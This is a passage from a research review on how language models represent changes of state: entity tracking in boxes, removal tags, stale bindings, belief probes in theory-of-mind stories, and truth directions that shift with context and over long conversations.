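- **Group D** acts in early layers at the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1". It gathers information from that phrase, including the watch's order label.
- **Group C** acts in middle layers at the box number in "Box 1 contains the". It attends to the earlier mention of Box 1 and brings the label forward.
- **Group B** acts at the final "the" and collects the label from the box number.
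- **Group A** acts at the same "the" in later layers. It uses the label to attend to the word "watch" and raises its score as the next word.

The route for the peach, which was in Box 1 from the start, has the same four stages. The two routes share many heads in Groups A and B but few in C and D, but the Group D heads for one route could largely replace those for the other. Both routes also pass order labels through much the same part of the activation space. So PUT seems to add a second record for Box 1 and leave the first one in place.

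The model is worse at combining the two records. In texts with one PUT, CodeLlama-13B's most likely next word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its full answer was right only about 19% of the time. It often listed only the original objects or only the added ones. The four groups therefore explain how the model finds its first object, but not how it produces a complete list.

A swap works in a similar way. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models texts in which Box R holds a rabbit, Box S holds a sock, and the two boxes then swap contents. If the models rewrote the whole state at the swap, copying the activations from the end of that sentence should carry over the new contents of every box. Copying them had only a limited effect, mainly on the box in question, while copying the activations from the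 last token before the answer had a stronger effect for all the boxes. The models apparently keep the original pairs and, when asked about Box R, use the label of Box S to find the sock.

### Removing an object

REMOVE is harder to trace because, when it succeeds, the removed object does not appear in the answer. Tang and colleagues first compared each object's logit with and without a REMOVE sentence in the text. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities.

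In CodeLlama-13B, adding a sentence that removed an object from a box raised the logits of most objects, perhaps by making it clearer that the next word should be an object. The removed object's logit rose much less, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box. A rule specific to each box would not cause this smaller drop.

The researchers then looked for the source of this effect with 700 probes, one for each pair of an object and a box (100 objects and seven boxes). Each probe classifies its pair as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". For "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe for the jar and Box 2 should give "removed". The probes take as input CodeLlama-13B's activations at the object and at the box number in each phrase. For the pair that the phrase mentions, accuracy was high at both positions around layers 5 to 10, and higher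 at the box number.

To find out which signal the model uses, Tang and colleagues erased it. If the rows of $W$ are the weights of a probe's three classes, one can replace an activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. This projects $h$ onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which $Wh' = 0$. The probe's weighted sums are then zero, so it can no longer tell the three classes apart, while everything outside those directions stays the same. The researchers did this at one layer at a time and let the model continue the text. If it had been using the erased signal, the jar should come back.

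Erasing the signal at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the object again, and it still named the other objects in the box. At the box number, erasing the signal did not have this effect, even at several layers together, and neither did reversing it or strengthening the "exists" signal. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

For PUT, erasing the signal at the box number made the added object disappear from the answer. The method can therefore work at that position, which makes the negative result for REMOVE more convincing.

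### Why the removal is global

The removal signal that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object, and Tang and colleagues call it a remove tag. A probe can also read a signal for the object-box pair at the box number, but that signal appears to have little or no effect on the answer.

Word order may be part of the explanation. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model reaches "jar" before "Box 2". The activations at "jar" are the same whether the sentence then names Box 2 or Box 5, so a tag there can't depend on the box in the instruction. Repeating the experiments with "From Box 2, remove the jar" would show whether a model uses a more specific tag when it reads the box number first.

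Probe accuracy for the pair also fell steadily at the box number as phrases came later in the text, but it stayed more stable at the object. With MOVE phrases excluded, the probes at the object were almost perfect.

Tang and colleagues treat MOVE as a combination of the other two operations. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" puts a remove tag on the apple and an "exists" signal at Box 1. Erasing the tag at "apple" brings the apple back in answers about Box 0, as it does with REMOVE. But a global tag should also suppress the apple in answers about Box 1, where it now belongs. Presumably the new "exists" signal has to outweigh the tag, which would make moves more error-prone than the account first suggests.

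### Three predicted failures

In the original boxes dataset, each object exists only once, so a model that removes the jar from every box gives the same answers as one that removes it from Box 2. Tang and colleagues designed three tests in which the answers differ, with 300 texts each:

- **No-op removal:** the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
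- **Shared object:** there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should keep its pill.
- **Reintroduction:** the text removes the peach from Box 1 and later puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows the share of texts in which the model wrongly suppressed the object, and the share of those failures repaired by erasing the tag at the best single layer.

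| Test | CodeLlama-13B: suppressed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: suppressed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op removal | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Shared object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Reintroduction | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The first two tests support the prediction in both models. In the third, the 70B model almost never fails, so its 50% repair rate is based on about three texts. The 13B model fails often, but erasing the tag helps in only a quarter of cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that reintroduction also requires the model to put two operations in the right order, which erasing a tag can't fix.

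The no-op test gives the highest failure rates, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If someone asks for the hat to be taken out of Box 0 when it is in Box 3, a reasonable listener might conclude that they named the wrong box and want the hat removed anyway. The shared-object test avoids this ambiguity, so its rates of 56% and 27% are better evidence for global removal. Some of those omissions may still have another cause, because CodeLlama-13B often gives incomplete lists. Running the same texts without the REMOVE sentence would show how often the model leaves out the pill anyway.

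### A correct reading that the model ignores

The model's answers mostly follow the cruder tag on the object, even though probes would have been more accurate at the box number. An experimenter who compared probes at the two places might therefore have concluded that the model tracks which box each object has left. The model does encode this, at least briefly, but ordinary test texts don't reveal which signal its answers depend on, because both signals lead to the same answer.

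Probe results could be misleading in the same way in the oranges example. After "he did", a probe might correctly decode that Noah left oranges in the garage, while the model answers "yes" because of a cruder signal that indicates only that something about oranges is now true. Asking whether Noah left oranges in the kitchen would distinguish the two, because a model that relies on the cruder signal may answer "yes" to that question too.

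### How far the interventions go

Erasing a signal tests only what a linear probe can read at the chosen place. The model could hold the object-box pair in another form, or at tokens the intervention didn't touch. There is some evidence for this. Removing an object from the box in question lowered the object's rank more than removing it from another box did, so a box-specific signal probably has some effect, although the global influence is stronger.

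The repair rates are also somewhat flattering, since they come from the best single layer for each test.

The experiments also don't trace how the tag reaches the answer. Tang and colleagues tried to redirect a removal to another object by its order label, copying an entire REMOVE phrase between texts, but this worked only about 15% of the time. REMOVE therefore doesn't seem to use the same route as PUT, and there is no equivalent of the four groups of heads for it.

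The main erasing experiments used one-operation texts that the model had answered correctly. CodeLlama-13B often fails even with one operation. After a single REMOVE, the first object in its answer was right 84% of the time, but the full answer was right only 32% of the time. Its errors on these ordinary texts were not consistently linked to how strongly it suppressed the removed object, so many of them must have another cause.

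### Too many old values

A change can also replace one value with another, as when a user changes a meal preference from gluten-free to Mediterranean. Dokme and Heck found that probes can still read both values after such updates, so the model has to select the current one. Across eight models, probes read the old value at its original mention with 87 to 90% accuracy and the new value at its own mention with 89 to 94%.

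In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reassigned a variable and asked Qwen2.5-7B for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the same variable, an error they call stale binding. The model made almost no errors on texts of the same length without reassignments.

They explain this with a simplified one-layer model, in which the probability of copying a value equals the attention on its position. If the current value has attention score $s_c$ and each of $k$ old values has score $s_o$, then

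$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k\,e^{s_o}}$$

If the current value and eight old values have equal scores, the current value gets one ninth of the attention. To get more than half, its score must exceed theirs by more than $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of old values. This is about 2.1 for eight old values and 4.2 for 64. A model can therefore give more attention to the current value than to any single old one and still usually answer with an old one.

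Interventions on Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues took failed runs and replaced the attention keys of the old values with keys from matching successful runs. This closed 49% of the gap between failed and successful runs in how strongly the model preferred the current value. Replacing the current value's key instead weakened that preference. The failures came from attention to the old values, and the current value was still available to the model.

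Much stronger models also lose track of the current state when the changes are numerous and depend on one another. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that pass items between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other responses were cut off at the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. These logs resemble the shuffling task more than a changed meal preference, because the result of each operation depends on earlier ones. The failures may come from the long calculation rather than from attention to old values, but outside researchers can't inspect these models' internals to check.

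## Do models update what a character believes?

In the story about Bob and Carla, adding that Carla can see Bob changes what she believes about the bottle but not what the bottle contains. Edits like this test updating well because the model has to change one fact and leave a closely related one alone. Some recent models do this reliably when the text is explicit about who saw what. Probes can also detect a character's beliefs in the activations, though less reliably than they detect the facts of the story, and they may partly be picking up a more general signal that something is out of date.

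### A bag of popcorn with the wrong label

In a false-belief task, a character believes something that the reader knows is false. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after "She believes that the bag is full of".

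*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) edits a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. One edit makes the bag clear plastic and removes the statement that Sam can't see inside. This changes what Sam should believe is in the bag, but not what it contains. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to "chocolate" as Sam's belief. When the bag was opaque but Sam couldn't read the label, it assigned "chocolate" 98%.

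The failure depended on the wording. When the transparent story ended with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. This ending depends on the same belief as the ending that the model failed on, but the model gave the opposite answer. An accidental extra space between two sentences made "chocolate" the more likely word again.

### Which inference failed?

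In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) rewrote the transparent stories one step at a time. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a "jam" label. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used 14 stories and asked about each version 20 times.

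| Change to the transparent story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

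GPT-4's 20% is far below chance because it mostly gave the answer that would be right for an opaque container. Explaining that the container was transparent made no difference, while saying that Anna looked at it doubled the accuracy. Only the version where Anna recognises the contents brought GPT-4 to about the level an earlier study had reported for opaque containers.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. However, the successful rewrite nearly states the answer, and making that inference is arguably part of understanding other people. The stories may also be misleading. People did relatively poorly on the transparent version too, perhaps because they expected the label to matter if the story mentioned it.

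If a model never infers that Anna recognised the ice cream, a probe may correctly read "Anna thinks it is jam" from the model's activations. The experimenter would count this as a failed belief update, although the model's error was missing the earlier inference.

### How newer models do

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 passages. In each passage, somebody moves an object while another character is either present or absent. The model completes a sentence such as "John believes the book is in the". Only 14 models reliably shifted their probabilities in the right direction when the character's presence changed. The best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, but the largest in the main test had only about 32 billion parameters.

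Models do better on shorter stories. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. They varied the order of the painters so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, while three with 3 billion did not. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases.

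These texts state who saw what, so the model doesn't have to make the inference that GPT-4 missed with the transparent container. Longer stories can still be very hard. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Sclar and colleagues in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects. GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on stories sampled adversarially to find ones that models get wrong, so these scores don't estimate accuracy on typical stories.

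### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained some of the first probes for characters' beliefs in language models. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. In one sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher follows, with one label for whether it is true and another for whether Noor believes it.

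| Statement | In reality | For Noor, if she saw the swap | For Noor, if she didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | True | True | False |
| "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" | False | False | True |

They trained a separate linear probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B, at the last token of the statement. Probes on many heads throughout the model, except in the first layers, could predict whether the statement was actually true. When predicting whether Noor believed it, most probes did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

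Noor's label depends on both which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. Separate traces of these two facts would give a score of at most 75%, as with "leave" and "forget" in the oranges example. The best heads scored somewhat higher, which suggests that they combine the two. But Mistral-7B has about a thousand heads, and choosing the best of them inflates the score.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads while the model answered questions about such stories. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly and the share of stories where it was right in both versions.

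| Model and steering direction | She saw the swap | She didn't | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

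The direction for the character's view had almost no effect by itself. Only directions that also pushed against reality helped with false beliefs. In Mistral-7B, the combined direction nearly doubled the share of stories with both answers right. In DeepSeek-7B, that share barely changed, so the steering mainly shifted the model's preference towards the old contents. Reported alone, the 27-point gain on false beliefs would look like much better belief tracking.

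### The same probes with different prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, using the residual stream instead of individual attention heads. Probes for the character's view were about 80% accurate in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Chat training raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models. Probes for reality did well from the first layers and soon came close to 100%.

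They then changed the prompt in four ways without changing the story's events:

- **Random:** ten random tokens come before the statement.
- **Misleading:** a statement from an unrelated story appears alongside the relevant one.
- **Time specification:** the prompt makes clear that the statement is about the end of the story.
- **Initial belief:** the story says outright that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

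The first three generally lowered the accuracy of the probes for the character's view. Specifying the time was meant to help, because "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the start of the story and false at the end. Stating the initial belief did help, which is unsurprising for the stories where Noor misses the swap, because her initial belief is then the correct answer. The probes for reality stayed accurate throughout, falling only to about 95% with the misleading statement.

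Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent reality robustly but other people's beliefs in a brittle way. However, reality is the easier of the two to probe for. The swap happens whether or not Noor sees it, so the milk named last is always the one in the pitcher, and a probe for reality can succeed by detecting whether the statement names that milk. Such a probe reached 95% accuracy even on Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, and this suggests that the cue is easy to pick up. To represent Noor's belief, the model must combine that cue with whether she saw the swap. Random tokens may disrupt any such combination, including ones that have nothing to do with beliefs.

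The control probes, trained on shuffled labels, scored at chance. This rules out memorisation but doesn't show that the real probes were detecting a belief.

Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains from steering than the earlier study did. They steered with the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers about beliefs. This raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 47% to 91%. But the same vectors also improved answers about stories where the event changed nothing, such as a musician starting to play, so they may help a model choose the correct option in general. All these experiments used one dataset, so they don't show how brittle the representations are on others.

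### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs

A fairer comparison for Noor's belief would be something equally outdated that doesn't involve a mind, such as a photograph. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, the photograph still shows the truck on Elm Avenue. Psychologists have used outdated photographs like this since 1990 to test whether children's trouble with false beliefs is specific to beliefs.

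Sahin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B matched tasks about beliefs, photographs and Python code. In the code, `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

The study compares pairs of prompts that differ in whether the belief, photograph or list is out of date, in the correct answer, or in both. To change whether a belief is out of date but keep the same answer, the study swaps the locations. In one story, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper without Alice seeing, so she would look for it on Elm. In the other, it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches, so she would again look on Elm.

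They then copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, from one run into the other. If a head carries the signal that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output into the story where she watched should push the answer towards Juniper, where the truck was before. Juniper is the wrong answer in both stories, so the head can't have simply carried over the other story's answer.

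The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that carried the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads belonged to both groups in the belief task. When both properties changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its separate effects (r = 0.98). The division was similar in Gemma-2-27B.

Mostly the same heads were involved in all three tasks. Across the model's 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code. Adding the direction found with photographs to 22 of the belief heads shifted the logits in belief stories by 23 points towards the alternative answer, compared with 21 points for the direction found with beliefs. Transfer was weaker elsewhere, and in the photograph task the direction from code had only 23% of the effect of the photograph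 direction.

The logit shifts also overstate how often the answers change. In a separate test, Sahin and colleagues altered the signal in the residual stream just before the later heads. The heads' attention moved between the old and new locations as predicted, but the model switched its answer to the other location in only 31% of true-belief stories and 5% of false-belief stories. For the false-belief stories, a random vector of the same size left accuracy at about the same level.

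Position could also explain the effect in the belief and photograph stories. The outdated answer is always the location mentioned first, so a head could signal "use the first location". In the code task, copying the heads' outputs still had about 90 to 100% of its usual effect when the correct value appeared at the same position in both programs. Position therefore doesn't explain the effect in code, but the stories still lack this control.

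The heads also may not be detecting a mismatch in the fact the question is about. In programs where only one element of a list had changed, their outputs reflected whether the question was about the copied list, even if the element it asked about was the same in both lists. The equivalent in a story would be a signal that Alice has lost sight of the truck, whether or not it has moved. A story in which she leaves and the truck stays put would test this.

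### Belief, mismatch or story pattern?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the probe results of Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the models keep the two perspectives separate. This is reasonable, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. With only two kinds of milk, a model can get Noor's belief by working out what is in the pitcher and choosing the other milk if she missed the swap. To do this, it would need only a general signal for outdated information.

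Noor's belief is outdated in half of the stories, and in those stories one statement is true for her and the other false. A probe that detected only whether her belief is outdated would therefore score 50% on her label. A probe that scores well must read some combination of features, but that combination could still be a pattern in the words. If the stories say that Noor "sees" or "does not see" the swap, a head could combine the "not" with the name of the milk. Varying how she misses the swap, for example by having her leave the room, would make this shortcut less useful.

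Steele and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model uses information about whose view the question concerns. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe distinguished belief from reality with 100% accuracy. But the part of the activations there that controlled the answer worked almost the same way for belief and reality. A separate signal at the end of the question selected between the two. When they removed the belief signal there in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%. A belief probe at the colour word would therefore have been perfectly accurate without measuring the signal that selects the answer.

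This signal may not be specific to beliefs either. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper, reports that models use a shared mechanism for counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts. But a single "outdated" signal can't keep track of characters who believe different things. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, however, link each character to particular objects and contents, and a general signal could work alongside them by selecting the old value or the new one.

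A story with two swaps would help separate these possibilities. Suppose Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk, sees a coworker replace it with almond milk, and misses a later change to soy milk. She should believe the pitcher contains almond milk, which is neither the original milk nor the current one. A model that only detects a mismatch and returns to the original value would output "oat". Sahin and colleagues tested only one change at a time, with two possible answers, so their results don't show which answer the heads would make more likely in this story.

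## Do truth directions follow what the context says?

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true and false statements tend to separate. Early work found such directions using statements like "The city of Chicago is in Canada", whose truth doesn't depend on the rest of the text. When the text does contain relevant information, readings along these directions usually shift toward what that information supports. But irrelevant text can shift them about as much, and a long conversation can reverse the readings for statements about its topic while barely changing them for most other facts.

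### Statements that stand alone

In 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* tested whether LLaMA-2 models have one direction for truth that works across topics. Its main statements followed simple templates: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English word, one number is larger than another. Other sets contained negations of these statements, or two of them joined with "and" or "or". In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

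In the 13B model, however, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe fitted on one set would tend to swap true and false on the other. In the 70B model, both sets separated along the same direction.

In the steering test with Spanish vocabulary, the best direction for the 13B model came from statements about cities and their negations. It scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones, on a scale where 1 means the model's labels reverse completely.

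None of these statements had a context that could change its truth. Some prompts began with labelled examples, but a sentence about Tokyo doesn't affect whether Chicago is in Canada. A direction found this way might reflect only parametric knowledge. If so, its reading for "Chicago is in Canada" should stay the same when a story moves Chicago to Canada, and it would not help with the oranges in the garage, where the truth depends on the context.

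### Premises that change a hypothesis

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before each statement and measured how much the premise changed the probe's output. Each premise either supports or contradicts its statement, and the pairs come from two existing datasets. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model can't see, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" followed by the statement "The children are wet". EntailmentBank contains school science questions, with premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere".

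Every premise in the prompt ends with "is correct" or "is incorrect", and so does the hypothesis. The probes read the activations at that last word. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" is enough to deny a premise. Schouten and colleagues also replaced premises with unrelated ones, scrambled them into random letters, or left them out.

The probes came from four methods: logistic regression, difference of means, and two methods that need no truth labels and look for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite readings. One group of probes was trained on hypotheses without premises, and another on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises.

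Write $p(h)$ for the probability that the probe gives a hypothesis on its own, and $p(h;q^+)$ for the probability after an affirmed premise. The premise effect is

$$PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h)$$

It should be positive for a supporting premise and negative for a contradicting one. The first error score, SV, adds up the premise effects that go the wrong way. The other four express a shift as a multiple of the premise effect:

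| Score | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Shift caused by a scrambled premise $\tilde q$ | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ |
| E2 | Shift caused by an unrelated premise $q'$ | $\lvert p(h;q')-p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ |
| E3 | A denied premise $q^-$ still pushes the way the affirmed one did | $\max\{(p(h;q^-)-p(h))\,/\,PE,\ 0\}$ |
| E4 | Denying the premise makes a difference | $\lvert p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ |

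In an invented example, a probe gives "The children are wet" a probability of 0.50 with no premise and 0.75 after the premise about the water, so the premise effect is 0.25. After an unrelated premise about a man playing a guitar, the probability is 0.60, a shift of 0.10, so E2 is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. If the premise about the water is labelled incorrect in the text and the probability is 0.55, then E3 is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and E4 is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

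E3 and E4 can't both be zero, because they rest on opposite assumptions. E3 assumes that the model accepts what the text asserts, so a denied premise should give no support. E4 assumes that the model relies on its own estimate of the premise and ignores whether the text asserts or denies it. For following edits, we want a low E3 and an E4 of around 1 or higher.

### One word, two very different results

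The table gives results for the logistic regression probes at their most accurate layers. The two middle columns show the average probability for supported hypotheses. With no premise, the average was about 0.50 throughout.

| Model and dataset | Trained with premises? | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | E1 (scrambled) | E2 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
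| | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B, SNLI | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B, EntailmentBank | No | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| | Yes | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B, SNLI | No | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| | Yes | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Even probes trained on stand-alone statements responded to premises, so their directions pick up some information from the context. But for most of these probes, a scrambled or unrelated premise changed the output about as much as the real one. Training with premises roughly halved these errors in several cases, and the larger model was not consistently better.

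E1 and E2 measure the size of a shift but not its direction, so even when a score is near 1, unrelated text may make some hypotheses look more true and others less true. The problem also appears without probes. When Schouten and colleagues used the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" instead, E1 and E2 for Llama-2-7B were 0.96 and 0.90 on EntailmentBank and higher on SNLI.

The effect of denying a premise matters most for small edits. On EntailmentBank, changing "correct" to "incorrect" removed most of the premise's support for the hypothesis in the 7B model. On SNLI, the same change had very little effect, even though denying that four children are playing in water, for example, leaves little reason to think they are wet. The 13B model's reading on SNLI fell only from 0.96 to 0.88, whereas a hypothesis with no support gets about 0.5.

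Denying the premises mattered least on SNLI and more on EntailmentBank. A likelier explanation than reliance on parametric knowledge is that the SNLI probes respond to how well the premise matches the hypothesis in content, whatever the text then says about the premise. EntailmentBank prompts also often deny two or three premises in a row, which makes the denial harder to miss. Reliance on parametric knowledge would have produced the opposite difference, because the model could already know the real facts in EntailmentBank's premises but has only the text to go by for SNLI's unseen pictures.

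Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to the premises, so there seems to be no early stage where accurate probes depend on the hypothesis alone. The team also compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In the later layers, probes on the tuned version responded more to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise, which suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat what the prompt asserts as true.

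### Moving the premise itself

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the direction plays a part in the inference by shifting the activations of EntailmentBank premises in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. They moved affirmed premises towards "false" and then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model treats the premise as less likely to be true.

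The strongest part of this result is that the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions. If attention had just carried the shift forward to the hypothesis, both would have moved the same way. But the largest change was only about ten percentage points, while affirming a premise in the text raised supported hypotheses by 35 to 40 points for probes trained with premises. Most of the premise's influence must therefore travel by another route, or in a form that this shift doesn't capture.

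### Does the company a statement keeps matter?

Unrelated premises might change a probe's output because the probe's direction partly tracks how truthful the surrounding text is. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that truth directions arise because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model can predict the next words better by tracking whether the text so far has been true.

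One study trained small transformers on pairs of facts that were either both right or both random. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a direction separating true from false appeared only after about 7,500. At around the same time, the models became less confident of the correct second fact when the first was false.

Their evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of "false" events from the same article were about twice as common as expected by chance. However, the dataset labels an event "false" when the article presents it as not having happened, so the label can apply to a true statement, such as a correct report that a meeting did not take place.

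A test on Llama-3-8B gives better support. The model assigned the correct answer for a new person about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 raised that probability again. So the value measured along a truth direction can change for a fact that hasn't been edited, and a test of small edits should keep the truthfulness of the neighbouring sentences constant. Their truthfulness can't fully explain the shifts in Schouten's probes, though, because premises made of random letters shifted them too.

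### Facts that flip during a conversation

Long conversations can have much larger effects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed written conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had taken part in them, then asked yes/no questions. They supplied both possible answers in turn and had a linear probe read the activations at "Yes" or "No". If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their margin is

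$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the wrong answers as more factual.

Their first probe reversed when a prompt told the model to give opposite answers, so they added examples with that prompt to the probe's training data. They wanted to find a direction that still tracks the facts when the instruction reverses the answers.

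Even this probe flipped. One of the conversations, which came from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions on the conversation's own topic. The model's answers changed in much the same way:

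| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The chakra questions are the clearer test, because people disagree about the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

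Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the flip didn't depend on whose words the model was reading. In a third conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding a turn in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras moved the margin partway back.

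Stories had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. This is arguably correct, since a user who asks whether anyone lives inside the sun after reading a story presumably wants to know about the real sun. But the result doesn't show whether the model represented what was true in the story.

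The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker flips, and the 4B version showed little change. Qwen3-14B showed the reversal under the opposite-answers prompt. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test Qwen3-14B on the conversations because it got only 52% of the consciousness questions right to begin with.

The effect of steering could also reverse. To test this, they fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer. With no conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed the model towards "no" on the chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "yes" on the consciousness questions. An experimenter who had checked only the consciousness conversation would have concluded that the direction was safe to use in long conversations.

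### Has the fact changed, or the direction?

Such a flip could mean that the direction still marks what is true and the model has updated what holds in this context, which is what we want after "he didn't" becomes "he did". It could also mean that the direction now marks something else, such as what the assistant in this conversation would say. In that case, the probe would look like a good detector of state changes but would not be one.

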